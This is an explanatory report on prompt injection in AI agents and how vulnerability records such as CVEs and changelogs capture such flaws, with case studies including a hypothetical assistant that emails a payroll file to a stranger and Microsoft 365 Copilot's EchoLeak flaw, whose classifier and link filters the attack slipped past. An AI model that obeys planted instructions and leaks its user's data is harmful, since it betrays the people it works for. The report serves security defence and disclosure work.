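# Data leaks and malicious prompts in AI agents, and how version changelogs record them

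## How agents can be attacked through text, and how software fixes are recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Agents have a kind of security flaw that ordinary programs lack. Text that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or someone else's email, can make it do what the writer of that text wants, and an agent with access to private data can pass that data to a stranger. Developers can record fixes using the version numbers, changelogs, security advisories and public vulnerability identifiers that already exist for ordinary software, but it is less clear how well these suit the new kind of flaw.

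### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing material, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

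The context window is all the text that the model processes at once, and it has a fixed maximum size. In Codex, the window starts with general instructions, a list of tools, and a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission. The user's request comes next, followed by the tool results. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, as Bolin explains, so a web page that the agent fetched at its third step is normally still in the window at its thirtieth. Codex condenses older material only when the window is nearly full.

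A misdirected model can do only what its tools and the harness's limits on them allow. Those limits may not cover every tool. The sandbox in Codex, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the agent will later take in, such as a document or a web page, without interacting with the system. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack.

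Both forms work because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, regardless of who wrote them.

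NIST calls the flaw behind prompt injection similar to the one behind SQL injection, while David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. They disagree less than it seems. Both flaws let data run as instructions, but a developer who takes the comparison too far will expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection, and David C sees a good chance that there will never be one.

Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and outside text. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and the roles are ranked by priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Other developers wrap outside text in delimiters or add a warning in plain language. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary. This may be partly because of how models represent such labels. In *Prompt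 Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the internal activity of several models and found that it tracks how a passage sounds more closely than the passage's label.

Training can still make a model harder to mislead, but how much harder is difficult to say because it depends on who is attacking and how often. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest attack already in circulation succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that the testers developed for that particular model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating an attack also helped, because a model can respond differently to the same task on different tries. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after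 one attempt at each to 80% after 25. Newer models have long replaced that one, so these percentages are out of date, but the general problem remains. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as reported in Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

### One email, two failures

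Suppose Maria, who runs the accounts of a small firm, has an AI assistant with access to her mailbox, her files and the web. She asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine question about an invoice. It also contains instructions, invisible on Maria's screen, for the assistant to send the firm's payroll file to an outside address.

The harness fetches the messages and appends them, including the hidden text, to the context window. The model then outputs a request to open the payroll file. Maria has given the assistant access to her files, so the harness runs the request, and the salaries enter the context window too. Next, the model requests an email to the outside address with the file attached, and the harness sends it. The model then produces a good summary of the morning's mail, and Maria doesn't notice anything wrong.

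The model accepted a malicious prompt when its output began to follow the stranger's text instead of Maria's request. The agent later leaked data by sending private information to someone not entitled to it. NIST lists the attacker's corresponding aims separately, as an integrity violation and a privacy compromise. This distinction is useful because a leak can be prevented even after the model has accepted a malicious prompt. If the harness had asked Maria to confirm any email to a new address, she could have stopped the leak.

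An agent can follow a malicious prompt without leaking anything. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does, so the candidate gets an interview. Some of the malicious tasks in the CAISI tests involved sending private files or a login code to an outsider. Another had the agent download and run a harmful program, which can be worse than many leaks.

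Leaks also happen without an attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts in industry and academia, mentions an agent that writes code that makes private data public, and a person who presses "approve" and deploys it. A filter for malicious prompts would not prevent this kind of leak.

Attackers often combine malicious prompts with data theft. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in agents from many companies. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviews the first half of the series and identifies recurring patterns. The attacks started by exposing the agent to untrusted content. To steal data, they also needed the agent to have access to something secret and a way to send it out. Any tool that can make a web request is enough to send the data.

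This makes it hard to say where the flaw in Maria's assistant is. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) examine a similar case and find causes both in the system, which did not clean its input well enough, and in its surroundings, where somebody had left malicious text. Different people can act on each cause. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that a vulnerability may arise from how components interact at run time, even if each one performs as expected. Wherever the flaw in Maria's assistant is, the attack needed the model to carry out one of its steps, which makes the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability.

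### How ordinary software records a repair

Developers of conventional software routinely give each release a version number and publish a changelog, also called release notes, that lists what changed in each version. Most entries concern features and everyday bugs. For a vulnerability, the developer can also publish a security advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Some security fixes, called silent fixes, are released with neither an advisory nor a changelog entry that identifies them as security fixes.

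An advisory usually carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label for one vulnerability that scanners, software companies and hospital security teams can all use to refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The programme authorises organisations to assign CVEs within an agreed scope, and the organisation with the best claim to a product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. If a flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a body higher in the hierarchy must decide.

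Under the CVE rules, two flaws that a developer can fix independently should get two CVEs, while several products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get a single CVE. A CVE record must name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw. The rules also recommend identifying the fixed versions, but a valid record can omit them.

Flaws are usually classified by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of software weakness. Severity is often scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on fixed questions such as whether an attack works over a network and whether it needs some action by the user. The affected version range shows which releases have the flaw.

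The CVE Program does not exclude agents. It forbids assigners to decide solely on the type of technology, and gives artificial intelligence as one example. But under another rule, some ways of attacking agents may not count as vulnerabilities. A method of getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not ordinarily count as one, and a filter that tries to spot malicious prompts seems to be such a technique.

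### A curl bug, from private report to scanner

A small bug in curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, shows the system working as intended. As in Maria's case, a secret could go to the wrong recipient, though no language model was involved. When curl used an access token for a web transfer and the server redirected it to another kind of address, such as a mail server's, curl might pass the token to the new host.

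An anonymous reporter privately reported the flaw to the curl project on 9 December 2025, according to the advisory by Stenberg (2026), in *[ADVISORY] curl CVE-2025-14524*. Daniel Stenberg also wrote the patch. On 30 December the project alerted the distributors who package curl for Linux, so they could prepare before the flaw became public. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-14524 curl* (2025), an entry in the company's bug tracker, is dated 31 December and lists a deadline of 7 January. The project released curl 8.18.0 and the advisory on 7 January 2026. OSV's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates the CVE record to 8 January.

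The curl project's own page, *CVE-2025-14524*, has all the fields filled in. It classifies the flaw as CWE-522 (insufficiently protected credentials), lists the affected versions as 7.33.0 to 8.17.0, and links to the code change that introduced it. For users who cannot upgrade, it suggests avoiding either that kind of redirect or that kind of token.

Only the bug's severity is debatable. Curl's developers rated it low, but its CVSS score in OSV is 5.3, which is medium. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026) lists the same score but gives the bug low priority because curl's developers had rated it low.

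The project also publishes a machine-readable version of the entry, curl's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026), which gives the version range as structured data. A scanner compares that range with the versions installed on a computer and raises an alert when one falls inside it. Many Linux distributors complicate the comparison by adding the fix to the older version they already ship. Ubuntu 24.04 has the fix in package 8.5.0-2ubuntu10.7, which looks vulnerable to anyone who knows only that curl fixed the bug in 8.18.0. The scanner therefore also needs the distributor's list, such as Debian's *CVE-2025-14524*, a table that marks each package "vulnerable" or "fixed". By 15 March 2026, one scanner no longer found the bug in the latest base images for Amazon's Lambda computing service, according to a notice collected by Intruder.

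This way of recording fixes relies on three assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. The first is that a flaw lies in a known piece of code, which is how the curl project could identify the change that caused it. The second is that a version either has the flaw or does not, which lets Debian give each package a one-word status. The third is that a fix removes the flaw, so an administrator who installs it can close the alert. Ordinary software occasionally breaks these assumptions too. For example, some fixes are incomplete, and under the CVE Program's rules these may get a new identifier.

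## How many recorded vulnerabilities need the language model to work

Some vulnerabilities in AI products are ordinary coding mistakes, like the one in curl, and don't depend on the language model. Others, like the flaw in Maria's assistant, can be exploited only if the model carries out part of the attack. Public databases do not separate the two kinds, so Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,888 records by hand for *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. Only 41 records, or 1.4%, described a flaw that needs the model.

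This share depends heavily on which software one counts. Ma and colleagues started from a broad list of AI components that includes general machine-learning frameworks. Among agent applications, the share seems closer to 30%.

### Two definitions, and a flaw of each kind

Ma and colleagues define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that an attacker can exploit only when a language model's action triggers it. The model might write harmful code that another program runs, choose a harmful action, or produce output that later code handles unsafely. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability also occurs in a system that contains a language model, but an attacker can exploit it without the model doing anything.

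CVE-2023-29374 is an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. A component called LLMMathChain had the model turn a maths question into Python code, which LangChain then ran. An attacker who could influence the question could therefore get the model to write other code, which LangChain would also run. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and says it affects versions through 0.0.131, but gives that version number only in the description. The vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a", so a scanner that relied on them could not match the flaw to installed software. GitHub's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023) has a machine-readable version range, but it gives the last affected version instead of the first fixed one.

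Ma and colleagues contrast this with CVE-2024-11394 in Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face. When Transformers loaded model files made with another library, Trax, it rebuilt their contents without checking them properly, so a malicious file could run code on the computer of anyone who opened it. The attack happens while the file is loading, before any model has produced text.

The Transformers flaw was also fixed slowly. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024), the vendor rejected the report in October 2024. The Zero Day Initiative, which handles vulnerability reports from outside researchers, published the flaw anyway that November, scored its severity at 8.8, and told users that their only real protection was to restrict their use of the software. *CVE-2024-11394*, an entry in the security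 company Miggo's database, lists 4.48.0 as the first patched version. That release left out the scripts that converted such files.

### How five researchers sorted the records

Ma and colleagues took their 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for those components and found 1,489 records in GitHub's, 550 in the US National Vulnerability Database and 1,751 in OSV. After merging duplicates, they had 2,888 records.

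Five security researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations, discussions and patches. They identified where an attacker's input entered the program, traced its path to the vulnerable operation, and judged whether that path required a language model. Each researcher labelled every vulnerability independently before they discussed disagreements. They left a vulnerability out of the LLM-in-the-loop group if the evidence was insufficient, so the count of 41 is more likely to be too low than too high. The paper does not report how often they disagreed.

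Ma and colleagues judged 2,772 of the records to be unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 consisted of 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, so the model was necessary in about 35% of the flaws that concerned language-model software. They divided the 41 into five categories by what happens to the model's output.

| Category | What goes wrong | Flaws | Example |
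|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | A program runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 | LangChain, CVE-2023-29374 |
| Generated queries | A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12911 |
| Agent or tool actions | The model chooses a privileged action or fills in its details | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server, CVE-2025-5273 |
| Output rendering | An interface displays model output that contains active content | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, CVE-2024-3402 |
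| Output parsing | Software misinterprets or mishandles structured model output | 3 | vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 |

Existing labels could not have replaced this manual work. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, has had a code for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since November 2024. In early December 2026, CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed only 32 records with that code. At least one seems mislabelled, because it describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets a user run code with administrator privileges, and it mentions no language model. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists another unlikely case, in which installation tools from Johnson Controls can load an attacker's file instead of the legitimate one. The LangChain flaw, which its CVE record describes as prompt injection, instead has the older, more general code CWE-74 (injection).

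### Why so many of the 41 are critical

Four types of injection and execution weakness account for 65.9% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws. In all of them, text that should have been harmless runs as code, a command or a query. The LLM-ecosystem flaws are much more like those in conventional software. For example, they let attackers read files outside the permitted folder, make a server fetch an address they choose, or exhaust a machine's resources.

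Ma and colleagues also found that 51.2% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws were critical, the highest severity rating. That share is larger than for LLM-ecosystem flaws or conventional flaws, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the differences. The abstract gives 15.5 and 30.3 percentage points, respectively, while the body gives 28.8 and 35.1.

The high severity probably comes more from what these programs did with the model's output than from the model itself. In nearly half of the 41 cases, a program ran code that the model had written, and a flaw that lets an attacker run any code usually gets a very high score. The LangChain flaw scored 9.8 partly because the attack needed no special access and no action by another user. That score was calculated with CVSS version 3.1, which has no metric for how often the model would follow the attacker's instructions. In the CAISI tests, that rate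 varied widely with the attacker's effort.

### Repairing the flaws

Flaws of this kind are easier to find than to fix well. Ma and colleagues tried to repair all 116 flaws with five AI repair tools, each paired with four language models. Two of the tools handle only Python, so they attempted fewer flaws. Each pairing received the vulnerable code and a description of the problem, but no information about the official fix. A repair counted as successful only if the program still built correctly, blocked every attack in the tests and kept its normal functions.

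The tests replayed malicious outputs that the researchers had prepared, rather than using a live model to carry out the attacks, which made the results repeatable. The experiment therefore measured whether the code around a model could handle bad output safely, not whether an attacker could get the model to produce that output.

On average, the combinations of tool and model repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 36.6% of the LLM-ecosystem flaws, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for the most successful combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, which repaired 22 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws (54%) and 42 of the 75 LLM-ecosystem flaws (56%). With MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands repaired 29% and 52%, respectively. Stronger models are now available, so these success rates are already dated.

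Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The unadjusted odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower for LLM-in-the-loop flaws, but only 22% lower after Ma and colleagues accounted for all the other factors they considered, such as programming language, severity and year. They take this as confirmation that the flaws are harder to repair. However, the paper gives no confidence interval for the 22%, so the real difference could be small. Better evidence comes from human developers' repairs, which changed a median of 43 lines of code for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 14 for the others.

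LLM-in-the-loop flaws are difficult to repair because a patch must close the flaw without breaking anything that users need. The tools produced a patch in 469 of their failed attempts on these flaws. In 339 of those attempts (72.3%), the patch passed the tests for one requirement and failed the tests for the other. In 219 cases it left the flaw exploitable, and in 120 it closed the flaw but broke something that users needed.

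One example is in LlamaIndex, another open-source library for building on language models. It ran database queries written by a model, and a manipulated model could use one to create files on the host machine. A repair tool's fix blocked all queries that contained certain words, including harmless ones. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

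The model in LlamaIndex may be just as easy to mislead after that repair, but its output can no longer cause that particular harm. If the developer can enforce the limit in ordinary code, an advisory for an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability can therefore truthfully give a fixed version, as the curl project did for its bug.

### Flaws in agent applications

Shen, Dai and colleagues studied a much larger sample of agents in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*. They selected the 50 most popular agent applications that they could identify on GitHub, and collected 221 vulnerabilities from the CVE database, GitHub advisories and public bug reports. The bug reports matter because some developers had fixed flaws without entering them in a vulnerability database.

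The largest group, 95 flaws, was in the user interface. These were mostly conventional problems, such as missing permission checks. Another 68 were in the agents' tools. In 52 of those, the application passed the model's output to a tool without properly checking it, which was the most common cause in the sample. Shen and colleagues call the result an LLM2Tool vulnerability.

Shen and colleagues classify 82 of the 221 flaws, or 37.1%, as specific to agents, but their definition is broader than that of Ma and colleagues. It covers flaws in how an application handles prompts or retrieves documents, even if the model plays no part in the attack. For example, one LangChain component read a website's list of pages and copied those pages into a knowledge base. A malicious list could make it copy private pages from a company's internal network. Shen and colleagues count this flaw as specific to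 agents, but it would be an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability under Ma and colleagues' definition.

A closer comparison would count only the flaws whose causes depend on the model's output: the 52 unchecked tool inputs, 7 flaws in parsing the output and 3 in displaying it. These 62 flaws are 28% of the sample. The figure is rough because nobody has re-sorted the 221 flaws under the stricter definition, but it is not far from the 35% that Ma and colleagues found among flaws in language-model software.

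### What developers did about them

Developers fixed or mitigated 133 of the 221 flaws within 60 days, and another 26 later. The median time was 11 days. They ignored or disputed 52 reports, and acknowledged the risk in another 10 but changed nothing. Shen and colleagues found that these 10 were mostly LLM2Tool vulnerabilities, and the developers' comments explain some of the reluctance.

A developer of Langflow, a tool for assembling AI applications, thought that even a sandbox would not stop malicious users, because there were too many ways to escape it, and that administrators should simply not let clients run code. LlamaIndex's maintainers took a similar view of a flaw that let a manipulated model delete database tables: "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL". They considered developers who built on the library responsible for using the feature safely.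 MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, was difficult to restrict because it has to run code to test what it has written. Some legitimate programs delete files, so banning deletion would interfere with its work.

Of the 159 flaws that developers had acted on, 43 remained exploitable, and 12 more could be exploited if the user configured the software badly. More than half of the 43 were LLM2Tool vulnerabilities. In many of the failed cases, the developers had filtered out some dangerous inputs but missed others. In 17, they had only issued a warning or moved the code into a package marked experimental.

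LangChain's PALChain component went through several of these stages. It answered reasoning questions by running Python code that the model wrote, and an attacker could use it to run system commands. After a report that became CVE-2023-36258, the developers blocked some dangerous functions. Researchers bypassed that block and then the next one, and each bypass received a new CVE. The developers eventually acknowledged that such a filter could not guarantee safety and moved PALChain into an experimental package.

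A user who followed only the first CVE would have installed the update and thought the problem was solved. Later CVEs corrected that impression only because researchers kept testing the same feature. Moving the code to another package did not remove the underlying risk either, but it made clearer that the developers did not consider the feature ready for production.

### Are these old injection bugs under a new name?

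A security engineer could reasonably object that little of this is new. Programs have been running untrusted text by mistake for decades, and most of the 41 flaws have CWE codes for that mistake. Even MITRE's code for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, is a subtype of command injection. Many of the successful repairs are familiar too, such as limiting what a database will do or cleaning content before a browser displays it.

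Some of the people who decide how to record these flaws also attribute them to ordinary software. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally apply to applications and frameworks, and that a model's susceptibility to adversarial input is a statistical property that application designers should handle. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group drafting guidance on AI vulnerabilities emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of models.

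The objection is mostly right about where the harm occurs, but the model changes the repair more than it implies. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by protecting a command that the programmer wrote. In the LangChain and LlamaIndex cases, the feature was meant to run a command written entirely by the model, so the programmer had no trusted command to protect. The developer instead has to decide which operations to allow, which is possible for a database used only to answer questions but much harder for MetaGPT.

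The comparison is weakest for the seven flaws that involve an agent's actions. When Maria's assistant emails the payroll file, the email is well formed, and the tool is meant to send email. David C suggests thinking of such cases as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can fix this flaw in a conventional program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage they can do.

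The choice of model can also affect whether an installation is vulnerable. In November 2026 Amazon published a CVE for Kiro Web, its online coding agent. If the agent repeated malicious content back to the user, an attacker could run commands in the user's hosted development environment. The record, which CIRCL reproduces, limits this to agents running "specific models" and names five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next, so two customers using the same release of Kiro Web could have had different levels of risk. Amazon fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything. The record gives the dates when the service was affected, 18 May to 30 October 2026, instead of version numbers.

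This weakens the assumption that a version either has a flaw or does not. MITRE advises developers to repeat their prompt injection tests whenever they change the model or update its weights, and to run each test several times because the results can vary. That advice would not make sense for the curl bug. It is therefore useful to separate flaws that need the model from those that do not, even if the vulnerable code contains an old mistake. Someone who changes an application's model should recheck the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, but does not need to recheck an unsafe file loader.

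MITRE's catalogue already allows part of this separation. It has a group for weaknesses MITRE considers specific to AI technology. The CWE Program has also added CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check a generative model's output. CWE-1426 fits most of the 41 flaws better than the prompt injection code, which concerns how the software builds the model's input. But neither code shows whether an attack depends on a particular model, so the person writing the record has to state this in the description, as Amazon did.

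### Flaws missing from both samples

Both studies cover only open-source software, where researchers can read the code and reconstruct an attack. They leave out the commercial assistants many people use at work, whose vendors often fix flaws on their own servers. Ma and colleagues also needed a published record for every flaw. If a vendor pays for a report but issues no CVE or advisory, as several have done for coding agents, the flaw is missing from their data. Under LlamaIndex's policy, SQL vulnerabilities were generally not eligible for a CVE, although the vulnerability that prompted its maintainers to comment did have one.

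The records that Ma and colleagues analysed date from 2023 to 2025, when many of the products were libraries for building applications. Agents with broad access to a user's files and accounts have become more common since then, and one of them, OpenClaw, has hundreds of advisories. More recent records might therefore contain proportionally more harmful actions and less generated code, and the severity figures could also change. Because there are only 41 cases, a few more flaws of one type would noticeably change the percentages.

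How researchers look for flaws also affects what they find. Shen and colleagues mainly considered attackers who want to take over the server that runs an agent. Someone who wants a single file from Maria's mailbox may not need to run any code. Neither study set out to count leaks that happen without an attacker. A leak that no one can exploit would not normally qualify for a CVE, however much information the agent revealed.

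## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a data leak fixed on the vendor's servers

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, disclose a company's internal data. The recipient did not have to open the email. Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

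### How an unopened email could leak files

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the context window. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so text from outsiders can enter the context window.

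The attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something the email seemed relevant to. Copilot then retrieved it, which put its text in the same context window as the company's private material. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in that window and include it in the answer. Copilot could not send emails on its own, unlike Maria's assistant, but its answer could make the chat window contact an outside server automatically, and that request carried the data to the attacker.

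The attack could take anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history, the names of the user and the organisation, and any files Copilot had loaded, but no other files. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything, though this one did require the victim to be using Copilot.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application that needed no specific behaviour from the user. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, sees it as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products. Both can be right, because the attack route was not new, but Aim Labs found a way to use it without persuading the victim to do anything unusual.

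### The defences that failed

Microsoft had put a defence at each stage. The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection and stop it from reaching Copilot's language model, but it let the email through. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce and malicious instructions can come in almost any wording, tone or language.

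Next, a filter meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers missed the attacker's link. The content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load material, then failed to stop the chat window from contacting the attacker's server. Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email, but the attack suppressed the reference. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

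The classifier had to infer the purpose of a piece of text, which nobody can do perfectly. The link filter and the content security policy are ordinary software, with gaps that a developer can close. EchoLeak was therefore an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability that also depended on conventional mistakes. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack. These might have needed separate CVEs under the CVE Program's rules, but the published accounts mention only one.

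According to Ravia, the underlying problem is that text from outside the organisation could direct the model to data inside it. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and add outside material only when the user asks for it. If Copilot never used a stranger's email to answer a question about an internal project, this attack would fail however persuasive the email was. The restriction would also make Copilot less useful, because a customer's email may be what an employee needs to know about.

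Reddy and Gujral worked only from published material and did not reproduce the attack. In one place they say their chart of which measures would stop which steps reflects "our tests", but elsewhere they call it theoretical and say they ran no experiments. The chart is best read as an argument about how the defences should work.

### Five months from report to publication

Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the full CVE record in a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April. Microsoft finished the repair in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft and Aim Labs both disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* (2025) notes that this was a day after Microsoft's monthly security updates.

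The repair therefore took about four months, compared with four weeks for the curl bug. Customers could have done little even if they had known, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Attackers would also have learned from an early warning where to look for the flaw.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Microsoft and the database's analysts agreed that an attacker could work over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality could be serious. But Microsoft also judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component into something with separate security controls, and that it let the attacker alter some information. The analysts disagreed on both points. An outsider cannot easily settle the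 disagreement, because it depends on where one draws the boundary between Copilot and the mailboxes and files it searches.

Nobody reported a real attack. Microsoft's entry, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "No", and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft did not explain in its entry how it checked. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because the employee would have seen little more than a missing picture after an attack.

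### Why Microsoft issues CVEs for hosted services

A server-side fix avoids the wait for distributors and administrators that followed the curl repair. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company can fix a flaw in a hosted service for every user at once, usually with no work for the customer. This leaves nothing for a scanner to find on the customer's computers and no alert for an administrator to close.

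In the past, cloud providers generally did not disclose flaws they had already repaired unless customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024). Some researchers objected. Data Center Knowledge reported that Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" patching a flaw in its Azure cloud service and playing down the risk.

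In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install or change, so that other companies could learn from the flaws. It cited a recent change in the CVE Program's rules. Under the new rule, an organisation should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE if it could cause significant harm, *or* if outsiders need to act or assess their risk. Microsoft emphasised the "or" because it means a serious flaw can deserve a CVE even after the vendor has fixed it for everyone.

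Microsoft also expected that some customers would not want to spend time on entries that required no action. It added a column to its list of vulnerabilities to show whether customers need to act, and began tagging the CVE records "exclusively-hosted-service". For example, the customer action field reads "Not required" in Microsoft's 2026 entry *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which covers a leak in the hosted assistant. The field reads "Required" in another entry from that year, *CVE-2026-41614 M365 Copilot for Desktop Spoofing Vulnerability*, which concerns an app that people install on their own machines.

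Microsoft promised this only for critical flaws. It has since published CVEs for Copilot flaws with CVSS scores below the critical range, but it also assigns its own severity ratings, so the scores do not show where its threshold lies. If a customer finds no CVE, Microsoft may still have fixed a smaller leak.

Other vendors don't necessarily do the same. In April 2026 the security company Capsule described similar prompt injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Microsoft assigned a CVE, but Salesforce had not assigned one or published an advisory by then, according to Capsule's research, as reported in a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app.

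### What the EchoLeak entry told customers

Microsoft described EchoLeak in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. In a short note, Microsoft adds that it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the entry for transparency. Customers could learn from the entry that a product they used had contained a serious flaw that threatened confidentiality, and that Microsoft considered the matter closed. They could also cite the entry's identifier when asking Microsoft about the flaw.

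An administrator who read only this entry would not know that the attack came by email, which data it could reach, or that employees could have triggered it by using Copilot normally. Those details come from Aim Labs.

It is also hard to tell when customers were at risk, because Microsoft's record gives neither the date the flaw appeared nor the date the repair was complete. The affected-version field contains only a dash. That is understandable for a service with no version customers can check, but Microsoft could have entered dates instead, as Amazon did in its record for Kiro Web. A company that wanted to search its old logs would have to guess where to start, and its investigators would also want a dated list of changes to Copilot's model and filters.

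The entry also doesn't describe what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft began removing some links and images from incoming outside content and added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. If customers control those options, some might want to use them, but according to the entry, no action is necessary.

The type of repair matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the product. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an earlier leak in Copilot Studio that Microsoft fixed within two months without giving the researchers any details. They retried their attack and concluded that Microsoft had mainly relied on a classifier that now recognised their text. Such a repair may miss the same attack in different words, but "fully mitigated" in a CVE entry could refer to either this kind of repair or a more lasting one.

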